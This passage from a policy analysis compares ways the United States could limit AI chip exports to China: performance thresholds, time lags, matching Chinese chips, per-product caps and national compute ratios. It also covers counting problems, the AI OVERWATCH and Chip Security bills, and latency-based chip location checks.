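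| Cap each product at a share of its US sales | Keep most of each product in American hands | BIS, in the January 2026 rule | Does not control China's total |
| Hold a national compute ratio | Keep a fixed lead in total computing power | Moolenaar (10 to 1); Phillips-Robins and Tan (8 or 9 to 1) | Needs a reliable count of China's chips |

### The same order under each rule

Suppose a Chinese company orders 500,000 H200s. If the United States had 20 million H200-equivalents and China had 2 million (both figures are invented), filling the order would raise China's stock to 2.5 million and cut the US advantage from tenfold to eightfold.

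Under a ratio rule, the largest export that officials could approve is:

Permitted exports = (US stock ÷ required ratio) − China's stock

At 9 to 1, that is 20 million ÷ 9 − 2 million, or about 222,000 chips.

| Rule | H200s approved, out of 500,000 |
|---|---|
| Fixed level of 4,800 TPP | 0 |
| Fixed level of 21,000 TPP | 500,000 |
| 18 months behind the newest | 500,000 |
| No better than Huawei's Ascend 910C | 0 |
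| 50% of US sales | 500,000, if American buyers have received at least a million H200s |
| Ratio of 10 to 1 | 0 |
| Ratio of 9 to 1 | 222,000 |
| Ratio of 8 to 1 | 500,000 |

A test of chip quality has the same result whether a buyer orders 5,000 chips or 5 million. Only the share of US sales and the national ratio would limit how many permitted chips a buyer could order.

### Limits on chip quality

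A fixed level is the easiest limit to apply, because officials can check a data sheet or test a sample. It also becomes stricter as American chips improve, because the permitted chips fall further behind. Supporters of a fixed level disagree about where to set it. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* describes a bill from Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, that would ban sales of the H200, a chip allowed under the January 2026 ceiling of 21,000 TPP.

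Even a strict limit on each chip's performance can let in a lot of computing power. About 3.3 million H20s, each far below 4,800 TPP, would match the total TPP of the 500,000 H200s.

A limit set as a time lag allows the sale of faster chips as American chips improve. If the speed of American chips keeps doubling every 1.43 years, the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, a chip 18 months behind the newest will always be about 48% as fast. The speeds in the table are illustrative, with China's best chip starting slightly below that level and doubling in speed only every three years.

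| | Today | In 18 months | In three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest American chip | 100 | 207 | 428 |
| Chip sold to China | 48 | 100 | 207 |
| China's best chip | 40 | 57 | 80 |
| Exported chip compared with China's best | 1.2 times | 1.8 times | 2.6 times |

The gap between American and exported chips stays the same in percentage terms, but the exported chip gets further and further ahead of anything China could make itself. Its lead would grow much more slowly if Huawei meets its latest plans, which imply that Huawei's chips will improve at close to the pace of Nvidia's.

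American companies moved to Blackwell chips in early 2025, so a strict 18-month lag would already allow sales of the B200, and would allow sales of Rubin from about spring 2028. The administration has not applied the lag this way. Eastland says in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that President Trump has repeatedly supported keeping both Blackwell and Rubin from China.

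Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), wants to use Chinese chips as the benchmark instead. Nextgov's *Resuming NVIDIA’s AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership* (2025) quotes his July 2025 proposal for a floating limit set at "a slight technical improvement" over China's own chips, which would give Chinese companies a reason to keep buying American chips. In an August letter (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025), he proposed basing the limit on total processing performance, performance density, link speed and memory bandwidth, and updating it using a yearly intelligence assessment.

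Phillips-Robins and Tan would allow exports of American chips only up to the performance of China's latest widely available chips. Like Moolenaar, they would count only chips that China makes in commercial quantities. Otherwise a Chinese company could build a few advanced prototypes to make better American chips eligible for export.

A matching test is difficult to apply because one chip can have less processing power than another but more memory bandwidth. The H200 has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's 910C and 50% more memory bandwidth, so it fails the test. The H20 has only a fifth of the 910C's processing power but 25% more memory bandwidth, so it could also fail if officials applied each measure separately. These results could change quickly. If Huawei makes its planned Ascend 960DT in volume in 2027, the H200 will pass on both measures.

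A matching rule also does not limit the number of chips sold. Moolenaar warns in his letter of "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips". He pairs the matching rule with a limit on total computing power, as do Phillips-Robins and Tan.

### Why a cap on each product does not fix the national ratio

The 50% cap does not guarantee that the United States will have at least twice as much computing power as China, because it applies separately to each product that BIS licenses and excludes chips that China makes, smuggles or rents.

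Suppose that, starting from the same invented stocks, American buyers add 2 million H200-equivalents of an older chip and 8 million of a newer one over the next year. Suppose also that China makes 500,000 of its own and buys everything the cap allows.

| Products BIS licenses | China's purchases | China's stock after a year | US advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 2.5 million | 12 times |
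| The older chip | 1 million | 3.5 million | 8.6 times |
| Both chips | 5 million | 7.5 million | 4 times |

Sellers comply with the 50% cap in every row, but the final American lead ranges from 4 to 12 times, depending on which products BIS licenses. Phillips-Robins and Tan think the January rule could allow as many as 2 million H200s, more than twice CNAS's estimate, and they warn that applying the same percentage to more powerful chips would narrow the lead further.

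A ratio rule controls total computing power directly. In his August letter, Moolenaar proposed limiting China's aggregate computing power to 10% of America's, counting both the chips China makes and those it buys. After the H200 decision, the House Select Committee on the CCP repeated in another letter that total computing power matters more than each chip's efficiency. Phillips-Robins and Tan put the current ratio at 9 to 1 or higher and chose a target slightly below it so that some sales could continue.

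A ratio rule allows more exports as the US stock of chips grows. If China buys nothing during the year in the example, the US stock reaches 30 million and China's reaches 2.5 million. A 10-to-1 rule would then allow 500,000 H200s, so officials could approve the order they had refused a year earlier.

A 10-to-1 rule might stop all sales for now. Most published estimates put the US lead in installed chips between 5 to 1 and 12 to 1, so 10 to 1 is near the top of the range. If the true ratio is 7 to 1, even the looser Carnegie target of 8 to 1 would allow no sales.

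### What a ratio rule would need

Errors in counting China's chips affect the export limit far more than equal errors in counting America's. If the limit preserves a ratio of 10 American chips to 1 Chinese chip, overlooking a million American chips changes permitted exports by 100,000, while overlooking a million Chinese chips changes them by a million. The Chinese count is also less certain.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examined how well governments could find and track AI chips under an international agreement. Of 20.2 million frontier chips worldwide, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to a named company. It had identified the buildings housing just 15% of them, though it was looking only for large sites. Hundreds of thousands to millions of chips had no known owner, enough to hide the whole invented order.

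One analysis found that tracking new chips is much easier than finding old ones, because so few companies make advanced processors and high-bandwidth memory. Satellites can reliably spot a data center that uses more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The analysis assumes that governments can monitor chip factories, but the United States has no such access in China, so its count of Huawei's output would be less reliable than its count of American exports.

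Officials would also have to choose a unit. IFP's ratios for new chips in 2026 run from 21 to 49 depending on the number format. A law that set a ratio without defining the unit would leave companies and agencies to argue over which figure applied.

The count would go out of date quickly, since China's stock seems to have grown by about 80% in the first ten months of 2026. Moolenaar's yearly assessment could miss most of a year's growth. Phillips-Robins and Tan object that one wrong estimate would lead officials to wrongly approve or block a whole year's orders. They also doubt that intelligence agencies are well suited to such commercial research, and they would add industry data.

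Officials could limit the damage from an inaccurate count by approving large orders in parts. If they released a hypothetical order of 500,000 chips in quarterly batches of 125,000, and had a better count after three months, they could still block the remaining 375,000.

### Which mistake costs more

Suppose the United States has 30 million H200-equivalents and the rule requires it to have at least 10 times as many as China. If officials think China has 2 million when it really has 3 million, they will approve another million that they should have refused. The true ratio will fall to 7.5 to 1, and the United States will need 10 million more to restore it. Officials cannot recall the exported chips, which stay useful for years. Phillips-Robins and Tan point out that DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips it had imported before the 2023 controls.

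If officials make the opposite mistake, they will refuse a million chips that the rule would have allowed. The industry could lose up to about $37 billion in sales at normal server prices, a serious loss. But officials can correct the mistake by approving the chips later, and while computing power is scarce, Nvidia can sell many of them elsewhere or use the same factory capacity to make better chips for those markets.

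Approving too many chips is therefore probably a worse mistake during a shortage than approving too few. That could change if supply catches up with demand, because a Chinese company that has rebuilt its software around Huawei's chips may not return to American ones. Phillips-Robins and Tan leave the choice of ratio to policymakers, who should pick a stricter one if they fear underestimating China and a looser one if they worry more about American companies' sales.

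The two benchmarks also create different incentives to mislead. A matching rule gives sellers a reason to exaggerate how good Chinese chips are, as McGuire warned. China benefits from hiding chips under a ratio rule, because a lower count allows more imports.

### Who decides

BIS sets the current limits by regulation and can change them whenever the administration wants. The AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill modeled on Congress's review of arms sales, would write some of those limits into law. According to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, the Commerce Department would send each proposed license to Congress, which would have 30 days to block it.

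The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Elizabeth Warren introduced in April, divides data-center chips into two groups:

- **Banned chips:** BIS would have to refuse licenses for any chip with a TPP of 21,000 or more. For chips that first went on sale after January 1, 2026, the limit would be only 4,800.
- **Chips under review:** for weaker chips, including the H200 and the H20, BIS would have to tell Congress the number, the buyer and the license conditions at least 30 days before approving a sale.

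Unlike a time lag, the lower limit for new chips would prevent the performance of exported chips from rising as American chips improve. BIS could not change the thresholds until two years after the Commerce Department sent Congress a national AI strategy.

BIS would also have to certify that each sale would not harm the American lead in total installed computing power. This would bring the idea of a national ratio into law, but the bill does not set a number, so one administration could require at least 10 to 1 and the next could accept 3 to 1.

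The April text would have canceled all existing licenses and barred new ones until 14 days after Congress received the strategy. It set no deadline for the strategy, so an administration could have ended the ban quickly or kept it for years, depending on whether it wanted to sell chips.

The Senate text gave Congress notice of sales but no special power to block them. U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a June version from Brian Mast, added a way to block them by joint resolution. Because the president can veto a joint resolution, Congress would usually need two-thirds of both chambers to stop a sale the administration wanted. The review would therefore mainly add publicity and delay. Under it, though, Congress would have learned about the 880,000 approved chips before BIS issued the licenses, rather than months afterward.

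David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI at the time, opposed the bill in January and endorsed a claim that it would handicap the president in dealing with China. Darrell Issa, a Republican on the House committee, warned that Congress is "not a good regulator", Roll Call reports. He suggested moving the review to the start of the licensing process so it would not delay production.

The sponsors then attached the bill to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) describes the July version, which would ban exports of the most advanced chips for 18 months. Before weaker chips could be sold, BIS would have to certify that the exports would not reduce American supply, divert factory capacity or give unauthorized users remote access. *US lawmakers push for tougher China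 export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported in November that the White House had contributed provisions on overseas data centers but had not endorsed the bill.

The bill had not become law by December 4, 2026, but the last lawmaker whose consent it needed had agreed to include it in the final defense package. Eastland reports that the package also includes the Chip Security Act, which covers tracking, and the MATCH Act, which would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. If the MATCH Act slowed Chinese production, a ratio rule would allow more American chip exports.

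An earlier bill from Banks and Warren, the GAIN AI Act, would have required sellers to offer their chips to American customers first and certify that they had no backlog of American orders, according to Mondaq's *"America First" For AI Chips*. In a shortage, that could have reduced exports to zero without anyone setting a numerical limit. Nvidia lobbied against the bill and Congress dropped it from the defense package in 2025, but the January 2026 rule adopted a similar condition on supply.

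### Would location checks make larger sales safer?

The Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips after export. Sellers would also have to notify the government if they learned that someone had diverted a chip or tampered with it, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). The version in the defense package would accept either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

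One proposed way to check a chip's location is to measure how quickly it responds to a server in a known place. Signals in fiber-optic cable travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds, round trip, can be no more than 1,000 kilometers away. A chip in Shenzhen would need at least about 25 milliseconds to respond to a server in Kuala Lumpur, so a fast response would show that the chip had not gone to China. A slow response would be weaker evidence of the chip's location, because network delays can also slow responses.

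This would be most useful for sales to countries such as Malaysia, where the main worry is that chips will leave the country. It would also make the count of smuggled chips more accurate, which a ratio rule needs, although it would not find those already in China.

Location checks would be much less useful for sales to China itself, because they cannot show who is using a chip remotely. Beijing might also refuse chips with tracking. Moolenaar's August letter cites a Bloomberg report that China had drawn "red lines" on the subject in a meeting with Nvidia.

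Chip companies have objected for other reasons. Technology trade groups, led by one whose members include Nvidia and AMD, warned in a letter quoted by Roll Call that "merely creating the impression" of greater US government control would damage trust in American products. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026).

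On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require specialized AI cloud companies outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which made the claim that tracking is infeasible harder to defend. Eastland reports that the software can track where chips are for government audits. It is still unclear whether a chip's owner could deceive the software.

### The case for looser limits, or none

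The Townhall article, by a former congressman, opposes all three bills and compares them with a law he voted for in 1998, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles to keep the technology from China. Foreign manufacturers responded by developing satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of US restrictions. He argues that chip controls are having the same effect. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, while American companies lost sales that could have paid for research.

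The satellite case shows the risk of controlling products that foreign companies can replace. Huawei's growth also shows that its production limits can rise. But Huawei still depends partly on stockpiled foreign memory and processors. Its latest growth also came while the United States was licensing H200s and Beijing was holding most of them back, so American restrictions cannot fully explain it.

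Officials could loosen the limits by removing the cap on H200 sales to China while still keeping Blackwell and Rubin chips out. This would simplify licensing and give Nvidia a better chance to compete. But IFP estimated that unlimited H200 sales could have cut the US advantage in new chips for 2026 from 21 times to between 1.3 and 4 times.

Dropping the limits might change little at first, because Beijing was reportedly prepared to accept fewer than 200,000 H200s in 2026. But the number sold would then depend on Beijing's policy, and Beijing could raise it whenever Chinese developers needed more chips for training.
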